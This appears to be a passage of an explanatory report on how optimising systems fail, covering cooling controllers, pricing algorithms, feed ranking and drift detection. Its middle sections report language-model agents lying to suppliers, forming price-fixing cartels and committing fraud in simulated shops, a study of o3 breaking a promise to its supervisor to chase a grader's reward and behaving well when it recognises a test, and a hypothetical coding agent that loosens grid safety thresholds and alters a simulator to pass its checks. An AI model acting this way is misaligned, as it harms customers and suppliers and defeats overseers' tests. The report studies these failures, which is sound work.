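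This is a much fairer test than comparing a plant with its own past performance. However, the trials ran only in spring or autumn weather, and the savings were smaller when it was hot and demand was high. An optimiser has few options when equipment is running close to full capacity.

The new controller kept sensor readings within the limits about as often as the existing one did. Both sometimes broke the limits, in some cases because the engineers had set them too tight.

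### Learning without dangerous experiments

A system that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions, and some may do damage before it learns to avoid them. This problem is called unsafe exploration. A bad trial in a computer game does no harm, but Meta (2022) warned that one miscalculation in a live data centre could cause a loss of power.

Luo and colleagues had to run experiments because they could not learn enough from old records. The existing controller followed fixed rules, so many settings in its records never changed. The early networks predicted energy use well from the weather and the demand for cooling but ignored the settings completely, which made them useless for deciding, for example, whether to run one pump or two.

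To detect the fault, the engineers took a real record, changed one setting and compared the change in the network's prediction with what cooling experts expected. They combined the results of many such tests into the main criterion for deploying a new model, even when its average prediction error was worse. They also threw out the existing controller's records and trained only on the new controller's, although there were about ten times as many old records and the plant produced only about 300 new ones a day.

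The new records were useful because they contained experiments. In 5% of its decisions, the controller picked at random from the permitted actions, favouring those that might use little energy. In the example above, it would favour B, which might use as little as 380 kW. It could never try A, because the filter had already removed it.

Other engineers have trained controllers without experimenting on the equipment. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how Meta trained its controller in a simulator built from the physics of its buildings, starting from real past conditions. A simulator can include heatwaves that have not happened yet, but the controller will also learn any errors in it. Zhan and colleagues consider accurate simulators of server rooms too hard to build, so they trained only on past records, with penalties for straying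 far from the recorded actions and for predictions that conflict with a basic symmetry of physics.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Residential* (2025) describes a learning controller in occupied homes that started as a copy of the old controller, so that it would behave acceptably from the first day. A separate fixed rule blocked any thermostat setting below 17°C.

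### Limits that needed rewriting

Building managers can usually tell when something is wrong with a cooling plant, but those in Luo and colleagues' project had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left the new controller with no permitted action. It then returned control to the existing one while the engineers worked out which limits conflicted. Several times, the engineers also found that the existing controller had done something the new one was forbidden to do, and they worked with Trane to relax the limits.

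Control also passed back if the new controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. Either company could switch it off manually at any time, and Trane's staff then had to switch it back on by hand.

Some limits covered a longer period than the forecasts did. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once in two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers therefore used fixed rules instead of the learned model to decide how many chillers to run.

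The cooling plant kept changing, so the engineers retrained the networks every day. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually made the chillers less efficient, until a cleaning restored their efficiency at once. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when somebody recalibrated the sensors.

The controller learned to compensate for a mismatch between temperature sensors. The water could be no warmer than 45°F at the sensor on the main supply pipe, but the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than that one. A chiller set to 45°F therefore produced water that measured 43°F at the main sensor, which was colder than necessary. The controller set the chiller to 47°F instead, which met the limit and saved energy.

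This was the right choice if the chiller's sensor was faulty. If the main sensor was reading too low, the water was at 47°F and the controller was exceeding the intended limit while passing every check. A sensor reading is a proxy for the true value, so an optimiser pushing against a limit on that reading will use any sensor error that saves energy.

### Cooling controllers in 2025 and 2026

Meta has publicly reported the most progress with this kind of system. Its controller sets the airflow into the server halls, where the temperature must stay between 18°C and 30°C and the humidity between 13% and 80%. In a pilot that began in 2021, it cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres. Most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling instead.

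Zhan and colleagues ran their controller for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in a commercial data centre in China. The operator first let it control four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. The controller never broke a temperature limit. On a small test rig with 22 servers, where mistakes mattered less, two other learned controllers kept energy use low but let the air get too warm.

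| Deployment | What the saving measures | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Energy per unit of cooling, compared with past performance | About 30% |
| University plant | Energy used by the whole plant, compared on alternate days | 9% |
| Commercial building | The same | 13% |
| Meta's pilot | Energy used by supply fans | 20% |
| Chinese data centre, 2024 | Energy used by the room's cooling units relative to its servers | 14–21% |

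These percentages can't be compared directly. In the Chinese case, the saving is roughly 1% of the electricity the servers used. The controller also slowed the fans and opened the cold-water valves slightly wider, which shifts some of the work to chillers that the measurement didn't cover. Zhan and colleagues expected the extra load on the chillers to be marginal and included a penalty for it in the controller's objective.

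Newer research focuses on proving safety and checking energy savings. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, calculate how sharply a trained controller's output can change when its inputs change, and use this to prove that temperatures starting within the permitted range will stay there. The certified controller reduced breaches of the comfort limits by 67% compared with fixed rules, but the 27.6% energy saving they report came from a different controller. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller for cooling valves that learns on the device itself, inside a fixed safety envelope, and estimates how much energy the building would have used without it.

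In a survey by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, 31% of operators said they would let a suitably trained AI system adjust equipment such as cooling within set ranges, down from 35% a year earlier (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026, *Global Data Center Survey 2026*). Donnellan and colleagues say that a lack of public case studies is slowing adoption, because the few companies with experience keep their results private to protect a competitive advantage. The supplier Vigilent, which has used machine learning to control cooling since 2008, says its product has never caused an outage because any fault triggers full cooling (Smolaks, 2025, *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*). That is the company's own account, but full cooling is a sound response to a fault because an hour of excess cooling only wastes money, whereas too little can stop the servers.

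### What made the limits work

Engineers can write a cooling limit as a number and check it with a sensor within minutes. Markets have some limits of this kind, such as a cap on the size of a broker's orders, but no instrument measures whether rents are higher than they would be under competition. Officials can write down a welfare programme's budget and eligibility rules, but the harm they most need to prevent is failing to help someone who needed it. To measure that, they would have to follow up the people they turned away.

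Cooling is also slow compared with the systems that supervise it. A room takes time to warm up, and the controller acts only once every five minutes, whereas Knight's router could pass its account's limit in about a second. House-buying and welfare decisions are much slower, but slowness helps only if a warning arrives before the damage is serious, and evidence that these decisions were wrong is also slow to arrive. Zillow kept buying for months before enough resales came in, and a family wrongly refused benefits may be in debt long before anyone reviews the decision.

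The old controller was a good fallback because it had already run the building and could take over at once. A trading firm that switches off its software still owns whatever the software bought. A landlord can go back to setting rents by hand, but the rivals' rents used for comparison may still reflect the software. A welfare office can return to caseworkers if it still employs enough of them, but that doesn't help people the software has already refused. Data centres have a milder staffing problem, since Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) warns that AI tools may weaken the skills of the staff who would have to take over.

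Finally, Google pays for the electricity and loses business if its servers overheat, so it has good reason to set the limits carefully and keep them. In Trane's buildings, overheating would affect tenants and patients more directly than the manager, but they could at least complain. Inflated rents harm tenants and wrongful refusals harm claimants, while the landlord or the agency may see only higher revenue or lower spending.

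Some effects of Google's data centres fall on people outside the company. Google acknowledges in *Driving sustainable innovation for society* that cooling with water saves energy but increases its water footprint, so an objective that counts only energy ignores an effect on the surrounding area. Temperature limits inside a data centre also don't restrict how many data centres Google builds. Axios reported in *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) that the company's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached record levels in 2025, even though its data centres were becoming more efficient, because it was building AI infrastructure faster than it was saving energy.

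## How the risks differ when a language model does the job

A cooling controller can change a dozen settings and nothing else. Companies have begun giving comparable work to language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and are then trained to follow instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, note that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI tools for pricing, as has Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu. A language model agent with web search, messaging and a checkout system can run a whole shop.

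### Six differences

| | Conventional optimiser | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the objective | A formula in the code | Instructions in ordinary words, plus habits from training |
| Possible actions | A fixed list or range | Anything it can do with words and its tools |
| Knowledge of its situation | The measurements it receives | Broad knowledge of business, law and AI testing |
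| How errors show | In numbers, which may look good if the proxy is wrong | In plausible text, including invented facts |
| Who can misuse it | Its operator, or people who can distort its data | The same people, and anyone who can send it a message |
| What a test before release can cover | Sometimes every situation it can meet | A sample, which the model may recognise as a test |

Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers are the simplest example in the first column. Each seller could face only 225 situations, so a tester could list the price it would charge in every one. Large optimisers such as Meta's advertising system are much harder to check, but their actions are still limited to things like raising or lowering a bid.

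A language model that sets prices may also be able to email competitors. Its input includes every message and note it has received, so no tester could list all the possible inputs. American bank guidance on models covers conventional models but excludes generative and agentic AI.

Misusing a language model also takes less skill. Navinder Singh Sarao needed special software and very large orders to mislead trading programs, whereas a customer can try to mislead a shopkeeping agent by chatting to it. Language models are easier to investigate in one respect, because they usually write out some reasoning before they act. That reasoning doesn't always match what they do, but it is more informative than a table of 3,375 numbers.

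### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues tested language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Two models each set a price in each of 300 periods. Each period, a model received its production cost, a maximum price, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It then wrote its reasoning, new notes and a price. The researchers did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a computer, and the models could not exchange messages.

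The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. The researchers wrote two versions of the instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority and told the model to explore different strategies. The first added only that it should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

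Both versions, each tested in 21 runs, led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the second version and were substantially higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92. The hint about undercutting added no new information, since GPT-4 with the first instructions also answered, in all 20 tries, that a lower price would sell more.

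The table shows three of the later comparisons on Calvano and colleagues' scale, where a profit gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The gains are calculated from the average profits that Fish and colleagues report.

| Model and instructions | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, second version | 1.69 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, second version, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 0.52 |
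| GPT-5.2, first version | 1.79 | 0.43 |

The middle row is surprising because a seller that cares little about the future should be keen to undercut. Q-learning sellers priced almost competitively when the researchers cut the weight on future profit. Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit made almost no difference, and it mentioned price wars more often in its notes. An engineer can predict the effect of changing a number in a formula more reliably than the effect of a sentence in a prompt.

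The same was true in simulated auctions. Bidders made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when they were told in their instructions that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.6% when they were told that higher bids win more often.

These results weaken two objections to the Q-learning experiments. If sellers set one price an hour, 300 periods take less than a fortnight, whereas Q-learning would need more than a century. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when the two sellers had different instructions. But the seller with the second version of the instructions then earned more, and its rival charged less than it would have against a seller with its own instructions. A firm that compared the two versions might therefore choose the more competitive one.

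To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the price again. Prices rose by about 0.04, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. This suggests that the notes influence prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly levels, and the researchers had also erased the model's other notes.

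Fish and colleagues have good evidence that the models charge high prices, but less evidence that the threat of punishment sustains those prices. If one seller charged 0.10 less, a rival with the first instructions charged only about 0.01 less in the next period, on average. The evidence of punishment is stronger in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where a Q-learning seller cut its price by about 13% after being undercut.

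When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT about collusion, it replied that it would not help anyone collude or form a cartel. A shopkeeper who got this answer would still need to test the prices the model sets.

### A shop in an office

In 2025, the AI safety testing company Andon Labs and the AI developer Anthropic had a language model run a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products. It could search the web, message customers, keep notes and change prices, while people did the physical work.

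The agent lost money. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

An operator can give a language model the right goal and still get a system that doesn't pursue it. A pricing optimiser given correct costs would not knowingly sell at a loss, because its objective would rule that out. In this case, the operator asked for profit, but the agent did something else. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests.

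The second trial used newer models and better tools, and the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one of the most useful changes was making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Adding a second agent as "chief executive" helped less. The second agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

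Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. One employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months ahead, and both agents were ready to sign until somebody told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Another convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a vote had made a colleague its chief executive. Futurism reported that when Wall Street Journal journalists took over a similar shop, the agents spent their money on a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke. These customers could cause errors by asking for things, whereas house sellers could profit from Zillow's existing pricing errors by accepting offers that were too high.

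### Deception and price-fixing in simulated shops

Later agents were better at making money, and some lied to do it. In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In a multiplayer version, several models run machines at the same location.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports tests of three new models in September. Each started with $500 and played the single-player version six times.

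| Model | Average final balance | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up past prices and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

None of the three colluded on prices, but several earlier models had. An Andon Labs post from May, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, describes earlier Claude models that formed cartels and lied about paying refunds. Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and had dropped the other practices. The next model, Claude Fable 5, was deceptive again. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that did not exist, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing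 cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In a July test, the models could negotiate openly by email. The Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost the models $1.50, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it charged $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated management to penalise Opus 5.

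Unlike the Q-learning sellers, these models made an explicit agreement, and the emails would be useful evidence for a prosecutor. A cartel of language models could therefore be easier to prosecute than tacit collusion between simpler programs.

Much of the misconduct fits the earlier account of side effects, because the score includes the money in the bank but not what suppliers and customers lose. A language model can also use a wider range of methods than a pricing program. For example, it can make up a supplier's quote without having practised in that market.

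The tests also gave the models unusual freedom. In July, management answered every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never did. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* rightly cautions that a simulation does not prove how Opus 5 would behave in a live business. Behaviour also changes from one model to the next, so a clean result for one version is weak evidence about its successor.

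*FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tests whether how much responsibility a model has affects its honesty. It turns each of 159 situations from American court cases into three tasks: advising a user, drafting a message for the user to send, and acting on the user's behalf. In one situation, a company could describe product tests it had paid for as "independent". Across 20 models, with no added pressure, the rate of fraud was 3.0% when advising, 14.7% when drafting and 21.4% when acting, so a developer that tested only the model's advice would have missed most of the problem. Instructions to maximise profit raised the rate, and an instruction to obey the law lowered it.

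### Models that learn what the grader wants

The contrast between a formula and a set of instructions is weaker than the table suggests, because developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores the model's answers, for example by running tests on code it writes, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

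In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate the two. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

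Both copies then did the same coding job. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
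|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. The same trend appeared when the preferences concerned trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied by task. When the documents contrasted the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership without mentioning the grader, the effect changed comparatively little during training, so the late version had not simply become more suggestible.

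This was a single training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, but a model that follows the grader would also cheat less if it expected the grader to catch it.

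In both a pricing program that exploits its proxy and the late version of o3, trial and error strengthened whatever scored well, including behaviour that the people in charge might not want. But a Q-learning seller has no beliefs about how its reward is calculated, so to change what it does, its owner has to change the reward and let it learn again. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour after training on documents that merely described a different grader.

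In the report's notation, the pricing program learns which actions raise one fixed M. A language model that seeks reward instead works out what M probably is in its current situation and acts on that estimate, so its reward-seeking can carry over to tasks and graders it has never encountered.

A language model that seeks reward is harder to test than a pricing program. The program should behave the same way in an accurate copy of its market as in the real one, but the model may behave well because it has recognised a test. Højmark and colleagues saw an example of this when one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. They put the false information in the training documents rather than the prompt, partly to avoid this problem.

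### How dangerous are narrow systems?

One view is that narrow systems are less dangerous than language models because they cannot plan outside their task. A rent-setting program cannot detect that its owner plans to switch it off, and it cannot copy itself elsewhere or persuade an engineer to leave it running. Knight Capital's router lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 45 minutes, but it did nothing to stop staff from ending the trades.

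Marklund and colleagues give this view a mathematical basis. They imagine a very capable coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing power cuts and passing simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which risks a catastrophic blackout. A controller limited to a fixed list of safe settings could not change the simulator or set unsafe thresholds.

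Their main theorem concerns how much information about the designer's wishes an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the best average chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how much better the minimum acceptable result is than what a powerful system would achieve with a random objective. If the acceptable level is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is ideal, and a random objective would give about 0.001, D is roughly 4 bits.

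| Chance of reaching a particular outcome (p) | Minimum information needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits |

Many safe outcomes are unreachable, so the objective has to rank enough safe outcomes highly that the highest-ranked one the system can reach is still safe. The list can be short for a small, predictable task, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that an open-ended task might need millions or billions of entries, each taking terabytes to describe.

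The theorem gives only a minimum, so a low figure does not prove that a narrow system is safe. It also assumes a fixed objective and a system that knows its environment extremely well. Most language models stop learning before release and are not explicitly maximising anything when people use them. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models might still act as if they were maximising something. The o3 results are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

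The opposing view is that systems with no ability to plan can still do great harm if there are enough of them. Clicks, revenue and costs are easy to count, so a firm that pursues them can quickly learn what works and improve. A firm that pursues something harder to measure, such as whether its customers are better off, learns more slowly and tends to fall behind. Over time, more decisions pass to systems that optimise what is easy to count. No single step looks like an accident, and switching off one firm's system changes little if its competitors use similar ones.

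The earlier cases give this argument some support. The software that ranked patients by cost was widely used and predicted cost accurately. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that tenants paid an extra $25 a month, which would hardly make a tenant suspect the landlord's software but adds up across millions of apartments.

However, firms do act when their software costs them money, as Zillow did when it closed its house-buying service. They can take much longer to fix software when the loss falls on outsiders. Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of coordinated rents in data starting in 2009, and the federal government sued RealPage in 2024.

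Marklund and colleagues' theorem cannot settle the dispute, because it concerns only how well one system meets its own designer's wishes. A system that raised rents would count as a success if the landlord was happy with them, whatever the tenants lost. The theorem supports the claim that a narrow system is less likely to cause a sudden catastrophe, but it is also consistent with the claim that thousands of such systems can do a great deal of gradual harm.

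A company that gives a narrow system's job to a language model can end up with both problems, because the goal is still easy to measure but the model can take many more actions. Removing the agent's email access so that it can only set prices would prevent the lies to suppliers but not the high prices. The models in Fish and colleagues' experiment could only set prices, and they still charged more than the competitive level.

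## Detecting a failure while the system is running

Fish and colleagues could tell that their language models were overcharging because they had calculated the competitive price in advance. Nobody knows that price in a real market, so an operator or regulator needs another basis for comparison. Comparing the system's results with a second measure of the goal can reveal a wrong objective, comparing current data with older data can reveal distributional shift, and comparing people the system reaches with people it doesn't can reveal side effects.

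### Comparing the proxy with a second measure

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health-care software by comparing its target, cost, with a count of illnesses. Social media companies rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. They can make a similar comparison by asking users which posts they want to see.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the ranking algorithm of Twitter, now called X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. The users then saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

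Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. When surveyed, users on average preferred the algorithm's choices, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political posts, they preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations. An operator who checked only time spent or the average survey answer would have seen an improvement and missed the problem with political posts.

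An earlier version of the paper describes the political posts in each set:

| Political posts | Chosen by the algorithm | Latest first |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| Expressed hostility to political opponents | 46% | 38% |
| Came from the user's own side | 50% | 48% |
| Came from the other side | 16% | 11% |

The algorithm's political posts also left users feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

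A gap between two measures doesn't show which one is better, since people may give survey answers that make them look good. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked each user's 20 or so posts by the user's own answers. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from showing fewer posts that attacked the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A platform that optimised for survey answers would need another measure to detect this.

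The study is a limited test of the algorithm's total effect. It covers a single moment, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The algorithm also influenced the latest-first feed, because it affects which accounts people follow and which kinds of post get attention.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the gap between users' values and those in their feeds. They asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and measured which values appeared in their feeds. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the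 figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, but replies matched them much less, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, yet X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. That is plausible, but they had only 961 engagement events from 149 people and did not test whether replies cause the mismatch.

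### Checking whether the cases have changed

Lenders use models called scorecards to forecast whether a borrower will default. They commonly check for distributional shift with the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst sorts applicants into groups, or bins, and compares each bin's share now with its share when the model was built:

PSI = sum over bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

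Every term is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose half the applicants were employees and half were self-employed when a lender built its model, and the split is now 70/30:

| Bin | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
| Self-employed | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
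| PSI | | | | | 0.169 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. This shift of 20 percentage points has a PSI of about 0.17, so it counts as small.

Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, point out that these thresholds do not depend on the number of applicants or bins. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not in the other. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one rare group can dominate the result. For example, a group that grows from 0.1% to 4% of applicants adds 0.14 to the index, almost as much as the whole shift in the table.

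That framework turns the PSI into a formal statistical test of whether a change is larger than chance would produce. But lenders have so many customers that such tests can flag trivial changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable when the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. They suggest measuring the size of a change instead.

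A real change in the data can also cause a false alarm. Some scorecards treat several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, every applicant gains an enquiry, although nobody has become more likely to default.

The more dangerous error is a missed change. Suppose the mix of applicants stays at 50/50, but a recession doubles the risk in both groups:

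| Applicants | Share, before and now | Default rate before | Default rate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| Self-employed | 50% | 8% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 10% |

The population stability index (PSI) can be zero even when twice as many borrowers default as the model predicts. The index measures changes in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), but here the change is in the chance of an outcome given those inputs, P(Y | X). A house-buying firm could have the same problem if prices stopped rising while it kept buying similar houses in the same streets.

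The operator therefore also has to compare predictions with the results of completed transactions, as Zillow could have done with the houses it resold. These results arrive late. If default means missing three payments within a year, a lender must wait a year to learn whether 5 in every 100 borrowers defaulted, as predicted. Input checks can give a warning during that year.

Early results can also mislead, because the first houses to resell are probably the ones that were easiest to sell, and errors on them may be smaller than on the whole stock. It is fairer to compare batches at the same age, such as the houses bought in March and those bought in June, each after 60 days. It also helps to record how many houses in each batch are still unsold.

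### When predictions change the outcome

Sometimes the system changes the relation between inputs and outcomes. Researchers call this performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift caused by deploying a model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a bank whose estimate of a borrower's risk determines the interest rate, which affects the borrower's finances. It also cites evidence that Zillow's published estimates influence house sale prices.

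For example, a lender might charge higher interest to borrowers it thinks are risky. If 4% of a group would default even at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a point to actual defaults, then a prediction of p leads to a default rate of 4% + 0.5p. The lender starts with a prediction of 4% and retrains its model on the latest results each year.

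| Year | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 7.75% |
| Eventually | 8% | 8% |

The errors shrink every year until the prediction is exactly right. But the interest rates that the lender set because of the prediction now cause half of the defaults. The lender could not detect this from its own records, since every borrower in them was charged those rates.

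Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a model "performatively stable", meaning it is the best model for the data its own use produces. They compare it to an echo chamber, because the data are always consistent with it. They present a theorem that retraining leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Each retraining multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ, which must be below 1. ε measures how strongly the data respond, while β and γ describe how sensitive the model's measured error is to the data and to its own settings. In the lending example the factor is 0.5, so the gap to 8% halves each year.

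A video site can improve its predictions by learning what its users like or by steering them towards videos whose success is easier to predict. Both reduce its prediction errors, so accuracy alone can't show which one happened. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions are always possible, however strongly they influence events, but that they are often undesirable.

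The lender could find the hidden cost by offering the lowest rate to a random sample of borrowers. By the assumption above, 4% of them would default instead of 8%.

### Holdouts and long experiments

A holdout is a randomly chosen group to which the operator does not apply the system. As in a randomised trial, any lasting difference between the holdout and everyone else is probably an effect of the system. A holdout can reveal a side effect even if nobody knows how it arises, but only if someone measures the harm. For example, a company that tracks only clicks would miss any other effect.

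The holdout also has to last long enough. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run tens of thousands of experiments a year, and most last two weeks or less. Participants agreed that platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year, which they usually have to extrapolate from these short tests.

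Facebook once removed some of the penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, this group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, it was less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but was higher than in the comparison group after three months. In both cases, a decision based on the first few weeks would have favoured the worse content.

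Most participants thought such reversals were rare. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. This is reassuring for ordinary product changes, but a two-month test could not have caught what Facebook saw after two years. Companies also tend to stop tests with very bad early results, so there is less evidence about how harmful changes develop. The known reversals mostly involved changes to content quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games, where an operator has the most to gain from a short-term measure.

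Some companies predict long-term effects from short-term measures that correlated with them in past experiments. One participant described how this can fail. If users who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60, a team may start sending a notification every seventh day. Activity at 7 days then rises but no longer predicts activity at 60 days, consistent with Goodhart's law.

During a long holdout, some users miss real improvements and engineers have to maintain an older version. The system everyone else uses also keeps changing, so after two years the comparison measures the combined effect of many changes.

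Starting a holdout late can hide an effect entirely. In a seven-week experiment in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or to one that showed the latest posts first (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

| Feed before the experiment | Thought criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, latest-first feed | The same, algorithmic feed |
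|---|---|---|
| Latest first | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Algorithmic | 22.4% | 23.4% |

Turning on X's feed algorithm shifted several of users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was turned off. If X had drawn a holdout only from existing users of the algorithm, it might have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect. A holdout of new users, who had never seen the algorithmic feed, would avoid this problem.

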